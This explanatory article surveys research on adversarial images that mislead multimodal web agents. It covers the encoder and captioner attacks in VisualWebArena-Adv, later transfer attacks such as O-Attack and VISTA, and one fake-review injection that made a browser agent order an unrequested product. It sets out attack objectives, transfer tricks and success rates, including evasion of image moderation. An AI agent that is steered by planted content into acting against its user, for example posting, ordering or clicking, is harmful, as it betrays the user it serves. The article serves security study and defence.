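# Transferred adversarial images against multimodal web and computer-use agents

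## What is a multimodal web agent, and how can one picture mislead it?

A multimodal web agent is a program that operates a web browser for a user. The user types a request, for example for a green polo shirt, and a model that processes both text and images searches, scrolls and clicks through the site until the shirt is in the cart or the agent gives up. Agents of the same design that control a whole desktop are called computer-use agents. In both, one model, called the policy model, proposes the next action at each step.

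Online shops, classified-ad sites and forums consist largely of pictures and text uploaded by strangers, and an agent that relies on those pictures can be misled by them. Researchers have known since at least 2013 that small, calculated changes to pixel values can make a model misread an image, even when a person notices nothing unusual. Such images are called adversarial examples. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone can steer another person's agent by altering a single picture on a website, such as a product photo. Their study first appeared in June 2024, and its agents ran on commercial models of that time: GPT-4V and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic.

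### From screenshot to click

Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) assembled the three websites these agents work on in *VisualWebArena*, and designed the type of agent that Wu and colleagues later attacked. They built the classified ads site themselves and took the shop and the forum from WebArena, an earlier set of test sites for web agents. When the agent opens a page of search results for polo shirts, for example, a script first finds every element that a user could click or type into, draws a box around it and prints a number beside it. The model then receives a prompt containing the numbered screenshot, a text list that pairs each number with its element's text, such as a product title or button label, the user's request, and three short worked examples. The model writes out its reasoning and then a single action, such as clicking element 31. Software carries out the click, the next page loads,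 the script numbers that page afresh, and the cycle repeats. Koh and colleagues allowed twelve kinds of action, including typing, scrolling, opening a tab and going to an address. The "stop" action ends the task and can include a written answer if the user asked for information.

The numbers let a model refer to part of an image without giving its coordinates, which are much harder for a language model to produce. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, noted that GPT-4V could hardly give accurate coordinates for a dog in a photo. When they laid numbers over the regions of an image, the model could name a region by its number. Among the models they considered, only GPT-4V could use the marks. Koh and colleagues found much the same on the three websites, where the numbered screenshot raised GPT-4V's success rate from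 15.05% to 16.37% and did little for the other models.

Koh and colleagues model the exchange between agent and website as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of acting on incomplete information. At step *t* the site is in a state *s*ₜ. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and issues an action *a*ₜ, and the site moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁. "Partially observable" means that *o*ₜ holds less than *s*ₜ, so the agent sees the page but not the rest of the shop's database. This matters for the attack because a photo may be the agent's only evidence. Koh and colleagues wrote every task to require visual understanding. In their example, no text on the page mentions that a polo shirt is green, so the agent can learn its colour only from the photo.

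In early 2024, the best agents completed only 16.4% of the 910 tasks in VisualWebArena, while seven college students completed 88.7% of a sample of 230. Agents are much stronger now. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *WebArena-Pro* that the best agents completed 62.3% of a newer set of 300 tasks across 20 web applications, though the two sets differ too much for the percentages to measure progress directly. The newer benchmark still presents each page as a screenshot plus an accessibility tree, the simplified text outline that browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive software.

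### Encoders and captioners

Before a language model can use a picture, a neural network called a vision encoder has to turn it into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the image contains. The rest of the model works from those vectors, so if a small change to the pixels produces a large change in the vectors, it works from a false description of the image. The makers of the commercial models in the study keep the internals of their systems private, but comparable encoders are free to download.

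The best known of these is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training works on batches of *N* true pairs. For each batch the procedure compares every image with every text and adjusts both encoders so that the *N* true pairs become more similar and the *N*² − *N* false ones less so. The measure is cosine similarity,

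cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held more than a billion false pairings to push apart. The result is a model that can score how well any sentence fits any picture: a photo of a red chair should land nearer to the words "a red chair" than to "a sofa".

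OpenAI released CLIP's trained parameters, so anyone can run the model on their own computer and compute its gradients. These show how the score for the match between an image and a text would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. An attacker can therefore calculate which tiny changes would make a photo of a black phone better match the words "a white cellphone".

A captioner is a model that writes a sentence about an image. Koh and colleagues ran an open captioner, BLIP-2, on every image on a page and added its sentences to the page's text as alt text, the written description that websites attach to images for people who cannot see them. With captions, GPT-4 working from text alone solved 12.75% of the tasks, up from 7.25% without them. Agents that received the screenshot were also given the captions.

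The agents with captioners in Wu and colleagues' study work the same way, but another open model, LLaVA, writes the captions. In such an agent, the policy model receives a product photo twice, as pixels in the screenshot and as a caption in the text. Because the caption is in the same prompt as the user's request, an attacker who controls it can influence the agent much more than one who only makes it misread a colour.

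### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker cannot compute gradients on GPT-4V, so they make the image on a different model and hope that it also fools GPT-4V. This hope is reasonable because an adversarial example that fools one model often fools another that performs the same task, even if the two have different architectures or were trained on different data, as Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) explained in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. In the attacks they described, attackers trained their own substitute model, but open models such as CLIP have since made that unnecessary.

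*Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a surrogate as a model whose parameters the attacker can access and uses to generate adversarial examples. The target is the intended victim, whose parameters the attacker cannot access. An attack transfers when its image succeeds on a target that was not used to make it. An attack is white-box when the attacker has full access to the target, and black-box otherwise. Some black-box attackers send the target many trial images and learn from its outputs, but a pure transfer attacker sends none while making the image.

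Transfer is unreliable. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of adversarial examples that transfer from one model to another can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors. Attackers therefore often use several surrogate models at once, reasoning that an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another.

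Wu and colleagues used two attacks on images. The encoder attack, which they call the CLIP attack, computes a change to the image on several open CLIP models and relies on it transferring to the commercial policy model. The captioner attack directly targets the agent's captioner, LLaVA. Because LLaVA's parameters are public, this is a white-box attack on one component of a system whose main component, GPT-4V, is closed. It can succeed even if the image doesn't fool GPT-4V's own vision, provided GPT-4V relies on the caption.

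### One seller, one photo

A threat model specifies what the attacker can and cannot do, and results about adversarial images mean little without one. In Wu and colleagues' threat model, the user is honest and the attacker is another legitimate user of the same site, such as a seller or the author of a forum post. A seller can edit their own listing but not other people's listings, the site's design, the user's request, or the agent's prompts and parameters. In the image version of the attack, the attacker can alter only one image, called the trigger image.

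They may also alter it only slightly. A digital photo stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale of 256 levels. If *x* is the original photo and *x′* the altered one, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule is

‖*x′* − *x*‖∞ = maxᵢ |*x′*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ 16/256.

A red value of 120 may thus end up anywhere from 104 to 136. This perturbation budget limits the size of each change but not the number of changes, so an attacker can alter every pixel in the photo. Wu and colleagues took the limit from earlier work on adversarial images, where changes within it are commonly treated as too small to see. It is a rough measure of visibility because it does not test what shoppers notice. A shift of 16 levels will probably be easier to see on a plain white background than on patterned cloth.

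The photo is also a small part of what the agent receives, less than 5% of the web page's pixels in Wu and colleagues' setting. On a screenshot of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, 5% is a square about 224 pixels wide. The rest of the page shows other products, prices, menus and the numbered marks. The seller controls none of this, and much of it could contradict the altered photo.

Earlier work on adversarial images against language models mostly assumed an attacker with far more control. In a typical "jailbreak", the attacker is the chatbot's own user, who tries to make the model produce text that its developer has trained it to refuse. That attacker controls nearly everything the model receives, can fill the whole image with calculated noise, and knows which string of words the attack should produce. The seller controls only one small part of a crowded page. The model must misread that part, keep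 the mistake throughout its reasoning, and then click the numbered element the seller wants. But the seller has an advantage over the jailbreaker, because the victim is someone else, who may never look at the page.

In *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues consider a different attacker, who perturbs the raw pixel values of the rendered web page that the agent captures in its screenshot. This requires influence over the whole page, which a website's owner has but a marketplace seller normally lacks. Success rates from the two settings are therefore not comparable, even where both attacks cause the same unwanted click.

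Still, an attacker with only a seller's limited access is a realistic threat. In *Agent Data Injection*, Choi describes how a group at Seoul National University planted one fake review on a shopping page and got three web agents, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, to click buttons their users hadn't intended them to click. When asked to summarise the reviews, Claude for Chrome ordered a product the user hadn't requested, and Choi found that the attack still worked with Claude Opus 4.8. The case shows that an attacker can manipulate deployed products through ordinary user content, though the review was text, so it isn't evidence about altered pixels.

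Wu and colleagues also tested text attacks, in which the attacker adds one passage to a listing. They argue that pictures deserve more attention because a moderator who opens the listing can read a suspicious sentence, whereas an altered photo looks ordinary and the seller can plausibly deny having changed it.

### Illusioning and goal misdirection

Attackers in the study pursue two kinds of goal. The first, illusioning, makes the agent misread a fact on the page while it continues to serve the user's request. In one case that Wu and colleagues prepared for the encoder attack, the agent is meant to see a black cellphone as white. If a user asks for a white phone, an agent that misreads the photo may reason sensibly from that error and pick the seller's black phone. Other illusioning goals concern the kind of object, its shape, background or price, the number of reviews, a used car's mileage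 or the seller's email address.

Goal misdirection makes the agent pursue something the user never asked for. In Wu and colleagues' leading example, the user wants the agent to add the newest white headphones to the cart, but the seller wants it to leave a positive comment on the seller's own product first. Other such goals include upvoting a post, adding an item to the cart, and asking for a higher price when the user wanted a lower one.

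The line between the two is less sharp than their names suggest. Wu and colleagues count "this item is no longer available" as goal misdirection, although it reads as a false statement about a product. The practical difference is how the falsehood can reach the agent. A colour is visible in the picture, so an altered picture can make the policy model itself see a different one. Prices and email addresses usually appear in the page's text, and a new instruction is normally given in words too, so for these the attacker does much better by going through a captioner, which turns the picture into a sentence. Accordingly, the first version of the study reports goal misdirection for the captioner attack but not for the encoder attack.

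### VisualWebArena-Adv

To measure these attacks, researchers need tasks in which the user and the attacker each have a specific goal. Wu and colleagues made 200 such tasks by hand and named the collection VisualWebArena-Adv. The tasks run on the three sites of VisualWebArena: a classifieds site with 65,955 listings, a shop with products and photos from Amazon, and a forum with 31,464 posts from Reddit. The researchers host all three sites on their own servers, so no real seller or shopper is involved.

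Wu and colleagues built each adversarial task from an ordinary VisualWebArena task. They first ran Koh and colleagues' best agent on the ordinary task. If the agent failed, they drew another task, because attacking an agent that would have failed anyway proves little. If it succeeded, they randomly picked an image or text it had encountered along the way as the trigger. They then wrote an adversarial goal from a list of templates, making sure its success conditions differed from those of the user's goal. Otherwise, an agent that simply did what the user asked could have counted as hijacked.

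They also moved the start of each adversarial task from the homepage, where ordinary tasks begin, to the page where the trigger appears. Different agents take different routes, and the same agent can vary between runs, so some would never have come across the altered photo. Starting on that page guarantees that they do, and the attacker doesn't have to wait for an agent to find it.

Scoring uses components that Koh and colleagues wrote for VisualWebArena, which mostly check the state of the site after the agent finishes. If the task is to buy the cheapest red blanket, the check opens the latest order and searches for the right product code and the word "Red". If the task is to put a green polo shirt on the wish list, an open model answers whether the pictures on the wish list show a polo shirt and whether the shirt is green. Wu and colleagues wrote a check of this type for each adversarial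 goal. It takes the final state of the site and, where needed, the agent's answer, and returns 1 if the attacker's goal was met and 0 if not. In the headphones case, it searches for a positive comment on the seller's product.

These checks produce two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent achieves the adversarial goal. The benign success rate is the share of tasks in which it achieves the user's goal when nobody attacks. The two rates come from separate runs and need not add up to 100%. An attack can also succeed when the agent completes the user's task. For example, if the agent posts the comment and then puts the right headphones in the cart, the ASR still counts that run as a full success for the attack.

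An agent may have a low ASR because it resists the altered photo or because it lacks the skill to carry out either the user's or the attacker's goal. Wu and colleagues used one particular agent to select their tasks, which are harder for other agents. In the first version of the study, GPT-4V had a benign success rate of 82% with a captioner and 60% without one. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the lower success of attacks on agents without captioners to those agents' lower competence.

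The 82% overstates how well agents in 2024 handled the web. GPT-4V with captions and numbered screenshots completed about 16% of the full set of VisualWebArena tasks, and the gap is largely due to choosing solvable tasks and starting them partway along. With 200 tasks, chance alone can also shift a rate near 50% by about seven percentage points in either direction, and by more when a figure covers only the illusioning tasks or only the misdirection tasks. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that they really differ.

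## How can an image made on open encoders fool a commercial model?

In the encoder attack, the attacker writes down what they want the commercial model to see in a photo, then adjusts the pixels until several open CLIP encoders match the photo to those words. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (Wu, Koh and colleagues, 2024), the first version of their study, explains the method and tests what each part contributes.

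### Two texts and four encoders

For each trigger image, the researchers wrote a target text describing what the agent should perceive. For all but a few, they also wrote a negative text describing what the photo really shows. For the black phone, the target text was "a white cellphone" and the negative text was "a black cellphone". Some negative texts were a single word, such as "sofa" when the target was "a red chair" and "baby" when the target was "three adults".

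They computed the change on four CLIP models called ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-L/14@336px. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches before processing it. B and L mean base and large, the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels, and the last model takes in a larger version of the image.

Let *x* be the original photo, δ the change to its pixels, *y*⁺ the target text and *y*⁻ the negative text. *Eᵢ* and *Tᵢ* are the image and text encoders of the *i*-th CLIP model. The attacker looks for the δ that gives the largest value of

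Σᵢ₌₁⁴ [ cos(*Eᵢ*(*x* + δ), *Tᵢ*(*y*⁺)) − cos(*Eᵢ*(*x* + δ), *Tᵢ*(*y*⁻)) ],  subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/256.

The bracketed term is one encoder's score, which rises as the altered photo moves closer to the target text or farther from the negative text. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget.

Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two, with invented numbers. Suppose the first encoder places the target text, "a white cellphone", at (0.6, 0.8), the negative text, "a black cellphone", at (1, 0), and the untouched photo at (0.96, 0.28). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of the entries. The photo's similarity is 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.80 to the target text and 0.96 to the negative text. The encoder's score is 0.80 − 0.96 = −0.16, so it correctly matches the photo with the black phone. The attacker then alters the pixels,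 which moves the photo's vector to (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity is now 0.96 to the target text and 0.80 to the negative text, so the score rises to +0.16. If the other three encoders give +0.10, +0.05 and −0.03, the total is 0.28. The attack as a whole has made progress, although the fourth encoder still matches the photo with the black phone.

The example also suggests why the negative text is useful. When all vectors have length 1, an encoder's score equals the photo's vector multiplied by the difference between the two text vectors, here (0.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.8). Whatever the two texts have in common cancels out, so the attacker can raise the score only by shifting the photo from black towards white. Without the negative text, making the photo look more like a phone in general could also raise the score.

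The attacker finds the change in many small steps. At each step they compute the gradients, shift the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the total, and trim whatever exceeds the budget. Wu and colleagues used an existing procedure called SSA-CWA, which tries to improve transfer in two ways. It varies the image's frequency content (the balance between broad shading and fine texture) during the search, so that the result does not depend on one exact version of the image. It also favours changes in "flat" regions, where the score stays high if the image shifts a little. A narrow peak in one model's score probably lies somewhere else for another model, so a change found in a broad, high region is more likely to work on both.

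Their attack did use some queries, however. The researchers saved several versions of each image as they made it and had vision-language models describe them. GPT-4 then judged which description was closest to the target text and furthest from the negative text, and the researchers kept that version. An attacker relying only on transfer would have to choose without this feedback. If GPT-4V was among the models they queried, its results below partly reflect that selection.

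### GPT-4V's descriptions of the altered images

Wu and colleagues then had GPT-4V caption the finished images and checked the captions by hand. The caption matched the meaning of the target text for 58% of all images, and for 71% of those where the target was a visual attribute, such as the kind of object or its colour. A seller who wanted GPT-4V to describe a black phone as white would therefore have had a good chance of succeeding if the model was given the photo on its own.

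This was a stronger result than getting GPT-4V to misdescribe a photo in an arbitrary way. The attacker needed a particular mistake, such as describing a black phone as white, and most other errors would have been useless.

The researchers chose CLIP because people believed that GPT-4V and some other commercial models contained a similar, separate vision encoder, although the researchers could not check this. The attack also had some success against agents running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google described as multimodal from the beginning, so training a model on images and text together did not make it immune.

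Wu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, and again counted the captions that matched the target. In this comparison, the match rate fell from 71% with the full attack to 46% without the negative text. This fits their view that the attack has to move an image away from its original meaning as well as towards the new one.

The number of encoders mattered even more. Attacks on a single encoder had success rates of 9% for ViT-B/32, 20% for ViT-L/14, 23% for ViT-B/16 and 31% for ViT-L/14@336px, so even the best was less than half as successful as an attack on all four together. An image fitted to one encoder can exploit oddities that GPT-4V doesn't share. With four encoders, a change that works on all of them adds more to the total than a change that works on only one.

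### Fewer pixels, better transfer

The attack also depended on image resolution. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4V was more likely to produce the target caption when they shrank each trigger image to 180 pixels before computing the change than when they worked at higher resolutions.

Their explanation is overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidental features of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Here the attacker fits an image to four CLIP encoders. A colour image of 180 by 180 pixels has 97,200 values to adjust, while one of 720 by 720 pixels has about 1.56 million, sixteen times as many. With so many values, the search can find patterns that score very well on those four encoders but have no effect on other models. A smaller image leaves less room for such patterns.

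Wu and colleagues separated the resolution at which they computed the change from the resolution at which they showed the image to GPT-4V. The display resolution made almost no difference. This counts against a simpler explanation, that GPT-4V's own resizing destroys the fine detail of images optimised at high resolution. If it did, the display resolution should have mattered too. The result also helps the attacker, who rarely controls how large a website displays a photo. Still, the researchers inferred overfitting from the pattern of results and did not measure it directly.

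Later work on a different attack supports them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, compared several ways of matching an altered image to a target image on open encoders. The method that produced the closest match on those encoders had the lowest success rate on commercial models. An attacker who judges an image only by its score on open encoders can therefore choose one that works less well on commercial models.

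### From Bard to GPT-4.5

In 2023, before Wu and colleagues' work, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues used surrogate encoders to attack Google's Bard, a commercial chatbot. Their attack was untargeted, so any wrong description counted as a success. Li and colleagues put the success rate at 22% and the rejection rate at 5%. Dong and colleagues optimised the images with SSA-CWA, a procedure that Wu and colleagues later used to target particular false descriptions.

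By 2025 such attacks had become less effective against newer models. Li and colleagues examined the failures and found that the commercial model often gave a vague answer, with words like "blurry" or "abstract". For the SSA-CWA attack, such answers made up 21% of the failures on GPT-4o, 29% on Claude 3.5 and 75% on Gemini 2.0. The models evidently responded to the altered pixels but didn't identify any particular object in them. Li and colleagues also found that in failed attacks, the changes were spread almost uniformly over the image, with little recognisable structure.

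M-Attack uses a target image instead of a target text. An attacker might alter a photo of a butterfly, using a photo of a train as the target, so that the model describes the butterfly photo as a train. At each step, the procedure cuts a random piece out of the altered photo, enlarges it to full size, and adjusts it so that its representation in three CLIP encoders moves closer to that of the target image. Because the pieces overlap but differ, each region has to resemble the target on its own. The changes gather around the middle of the picture and begin to carry recognisable detail. Random cropping also makes it harder to overfit, since a pattern that works only when the encoder receives the whole image soon stops being useful.

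Li and colleagues reported success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and reasoning model o1. They also tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but their claim of rates above 90% does not cover those models.

### New attacks on the models of 2026

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) repeated M-Attack on ten newer commercial models and found that it succeeded only 36.2% of the time on average. FOA-Attack, another 2025 method, which also matches the two images patch by patch, reached 44.0%. Their own method, O-Attack, reached 77.1% with the same three open CLIP encoders and the same limit of 16/255, which is nearly the limit Wu and colleagues set. The improvement came entirely from using the encoders more effectively.

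The idea behind O-Attack also partly explains why transfer works. Nie and colleagues ran 1,000 captioned photos through two CLIP models and two open multimodal models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. They compared the models using centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely the pattern of similarities among all the photos in one model matches the pattern in another. A value of 1 means the two models arrange the photos identically, apart from rotation and scale. A neural network processes an image in successive layers, and earlier attacks had mostly used only the output of the last one. Nie and colleagues found that CLIP and the other models could match more closely a few layers before the end. The last layer seems to contain more information specific to each model. They could not inspect the layers of GPT or Claude, so for the commercial models this explanation is inferred from how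 well the attack works.

O-Attack therefore matches the altered photo to the target across a block of late layers. During the search it randomly switches off parts of the encoders so that the image cannot depend on any one of them, and it penalises an image that scores well on some encoders and crops but badly on others. It also uses captions of both photos, and rewards similarity to the target caption minus similarity to the original one, as Wu and colleagues' formula does. On six of the models, the average success rate fell from 81.4% to 64.2% when Nie and colleagues left out the text guidance, and to 71.2% when they stopped switching off parts of the encoders. With a single CLIP encoder O-Attack still reached 60.0%, so it depends far less on having several encoders than the 2024 attack did.

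O-Attack succeeded most often on Grok 4.3 (85.7%) and least often on MiMo V2.5 (62.3%). Between them, in descending order, were GLM-4.6V, Qwen 3.5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4, Step 3.7 and MiniMax M3. Nie and colleagues call all ten "frontier models", but the documents they cite for Claude and Gemini are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, neither of which was its maker's most capable model. On another 14 widely used models, the average success rate was 81.7%, ranging from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA-1.6.

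*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) argues that a commercial model may rely on different parts of a photo than the open encoders do, so an attacker can waste a limited budget of pixel changes on regions the commercial model largely ignores. The paper's method, VISTA, covers one small region of the photo at a time with a grey square and has a multimodal model describe what is left. If covering a region changes the description a lot, VISTA treats that region as important and concentrates its pixel changes there. It computes those changes using eight open encoders.

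VISTA comes in two versions. One uses an open model, Qwen3-VL, for the descriptions and sends nothing to the victim in advance. The other puts the questions to the victim itself, using 121 queries per image at a cost of 15 to 21 US cents. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the version without queries succeeded on 93% of images with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The queries raised these rates to 97%, 85% and 70%. Because the difference is small, companies that blocked suspicious series of queries would barely hinder the attacker.

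The search for important regions added little on GPT-5 and Gemini, where the version with queries still succeeded on 91% and 83% of images without it. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the search cut success from 70% to 19%, so the open encoders alone were a poor guide to what that model relies on.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also ran SSA-CWA, the procedure Wu and colleagues had used, and it succeeded on only 4% to 7% of images. The 2024 attack may therefore have become much less effective against newer models. But SSA-CWA's success rate on five open models in the same study was only about 1%, far below that of simpler, older methods. This suggests that it was poorly suited to the test or that the researchers had not set it up well.

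### What counts as a match

In the 2026 studies, a language model did most of the judging. The victim model describes both the altered photo and the target photo, and a judge model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the rating was above 0.5. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used GPT-4o as the judge and required only 0.3. Their results at stricter thresholds show that the choice of threshold has a large effect on the measured success rate.

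| Test, all at 16/255 | Similarity required | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, no queries | above 0.5 | 77.2% (GPT-5.4) | 80.9% (Gemini 3.1) | 81.6% (Claude 4.6) |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, no queries | 0.3 | 93% (GPT-5) | 81% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 64% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| The same, 121 queries per image | 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| The same, 121 queries per image | 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
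| The same, 121 queries per image | 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |

The threshold of 0.3 is low, but it accepted about as many descriptions as human readers did. Three people who did not know the judge's ratings read 300 of the victim models' descriptions and decided whether each matched the intended target. By majority vote they accepted 77.7%, while the judge accepted 79.3%. Two accurate descriptions of the same photo can also differ in detail, so a rating below 0.7 does not prove that an attack failed.

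A general resemblance may not be enough, though, for a seller who needs one particular detail to come out right, such as a phone appearing white. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy assigned three keywords to each target image and checked how many the victim model's description contained or implied. In the version without queries, GPT-5's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 88% of images, at least two for 35% and all three for 19%. These tests do not measure how often a chosen detail comes out right. Wu and colleagues' 71% in 2024 is closer to measuring this, although it comes from a much older model.

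The two studies also report different success rates for M-Attack. Nie and colleagues measured 42.8% on Claude 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though their more lenient threshold should have produced a higher figure. For GPT, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured the higher rate, with 96% on GPT-5 compared with Nie and colleagues' 29.1% on GPT-5.4. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are different models, which could explain that gap, but the Claude gap probably comes from the choice of photos or the way each team set up the attack. With 100 image pairs per model, chance alone cannot explain the Claude gap, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16% for their 9%. Neither study is a sound basis for concluding that one company's models are safer than another's.

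In both studies, success depends heavily on the size of the budget. When Nie and colleagues cut it from 16/255 to 8/255, O-Attack's average success on six models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. At 8/255, VISTA with queries still succeeded on 82% of images with GPT-5, but on only 46% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%. The high figures therefore depend on using the full 16 levels, although the average change is smaller, roughly 7 levels for VISTA and 9 for O-Attack. The three people in the VISTA study judged the descriptions, not whether the changes to the photos were visible.

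### One image and one question

In all of these tests, a model receives one image and a prompt about it, usually a request for a description. O-Attack also misled models when Nie and colleagues asked more specific questions. The average accuracy of six commercial models fell from 60.7% on unaltered photos to 16.1% on altered ones. In a test of image moderation, the attack reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 recognised from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised from 65.7% to 1.0%. A platform that relies on such a model to screen uploads could let most of the altered images through.

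More reasoning did not reliably protect models. Nie and colleagues found that O-Attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. In one case the model was not fooled when it answered directly but accepted the false scene after reasoning at length. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a slight drop in attack success on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 64% to 60% with extended thinking. If a model receives only the photo and starts reasoning from a false description of it, it has little other information with which to correct the error.

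The images can also survive the processing that companies apply to uploads. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 VISTA images by hand to the ordinary web versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and reported an overall success rate of 92%. They don't explain how they chose these images from a larger set, and the same version of the attack averaged 79% in their main test, so the 92% may overstate how well a typical image would do.

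None of these experiments tests an agent. The photos come from a 2017 competition on adversarial images, and the targets are everyday scenes from a standard collection, so hardly any of them resemble a product listing. The altered photo fills the model's view, so the model has no price, title or neighbouring product to check it against, and it has nothing to click. In Wu and colleagues' study, the encoder attack succeeded much less often when the photo was a small part of a web page, unless the agent first captioned each image separately.

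## Does the attack survive inside a full screenshot?

On a web page, the altered photo appears to an agent only as a thumbnail among other products, titles and buttons. Wu and colleagues measured how much of the encoder attack's effect remains there by testing it on agents without captions, which the altered pixels could influence only through the policy model's processing of the screenshot.

In the first version of the study, the attack achieved its illusioning goals in 21% of tasks with GPT-4V, 18% with Claude 3 Opus, 18% with GPT-4o and 12% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without an attack, the GPT-4V agent completed 60% of the users' tasks, the Claude agent 46% and the Gemini agent 44%. The attack failed most of the time, but a seller can leave the photo up for every agent that visits, so misleading one in five could still be worthwhile.

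When Wu and colleagues scored single steps instead of whole tasks, the attack succeeded 21% of the time with GPT-4V, 20% with Claude and 17% with Gemini. The attack's lower success rate with Gemini on whole tasks is probably partly due to Gemini failing to finish them, and is weak evidence of how well Gemini read the photo.

A screenshot in these tests could easily contain twenty low-resolution pictures, which the agents had trouble reading even unaltered. When there was no attack, GPT-4V got 89% of steps right with captions and 65% without them. An agent that can barely make out a picture is hard to mislead by altering it, but is also less useful to its user.

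Some of the attacker's successes may be accidents, since an agent that fails 40% of ordinary tasks may sometimes pick the seller's product without misreading the photo. Scoring the same tasks with the original photo would show how often this happens.

### Two success rates for GPT-4o

The version published at ICLR in 2025 reports 10% for GPT-4o, where the first version reported 18%. The difference more likely comes from counting different tasks than from a correction or a more robust model. The 18% covers only illusioning tasks. The later version gives a single rate for each attack, apparently over all 200 tasks, including the misdirection tasks, which an attacker can hardly achieve by changing how a product looks.

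The captioner attack on GPT-4V offers a way to check this. The first version reports 75% for illusioning and 57% for misdirection, while the later one gives 67% overall. If the later figure pools both kinds of task, and *s* is the share of illusioning tasks, then

75*s* + 57(1 − *s*) = 67, so *s* = 10/18 ≈ 0.56.

About 111 of the 200 tasks would then be illusioning tasks. If the encoder attack achieved none of the misdirection goals, an 18% success rate on those 111 tasks is 20 successes, or 10% of all 200. The same share fits a GPT-4o agent that captions its own images. Wu and colleagues first reported 34% for that agent and later 19%, and 0.56 × 34 is 19. Because the published rates are rounded, *s* could be between 0.50 and 0.61, but pooling explains both changes without any change in the model.

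The 18% is therefore the better estimate of how often an altered photo makes GPT-4o act on a false fact about a product. Each rate comes from about 111 tasks, so GPT-4V's 21% is about 23 successes and Gemini's 12% is about 13. Differences of this size between the models could be due to chance.

### Four pictures on a blank page

Real pages differ in many ways at once, so Wu and colleagues built a simpler test. They put the altered photo on a blank background, followed by three unaltered photos of other items, and asked the model to select the first picture that matched the attacker's false description. For example, if the description was "a white cellphone", the attack succeeded when the model chose the altered photo of a black phone. They varied the picture and page sizes, and ran each arrangement with and without text describing the original photo. The area shares below assume pictures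 and pages are square.

| Picture / page, in pixels | Share of the page's area | Success without other text | Success with text about the true item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2,048 | 0.4% | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2,048 | 1.6% | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 | 6.3% | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 | 25% | 55% | 38% |

Text about the true item lowered the attack's success rate in every row, by 7 to 23 percentage points and by 16 on average. The attack succeeded more often when the picture filled more of the page. Shrinking the page around a picture of fixed size raised the rate by 15 or 16 points without text and by 5 or 9 with it. Doubling the picture's width on a page of fixed size raised it by 10 or 11 points without text and by 16 or 20 with it. From the smallest arrangement to the largest, the rate rose by about 25 points with or without text, so a larger picture did not cancel the effect of the text.

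The picture's share of the page does not fully explain how often the attack succeeds. A 128-pixel picture on the small page covers four times the share of the page that a 256-pixel picture covers on the large page. The attack with the 128-pixel picture succeeded more often without text, 45% against 40%, but less often with text, 22% against 33%. Perhaps a picture with more pixels provides more visual evidence to counter the text, though this single reversal may also be chance.

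A model picking one of the four pictures at random would choose the altered one 25% of the time. The 29% in the first row is barely above that. The 13% is well below it, which suggests the text steered the model away from the altered picture.

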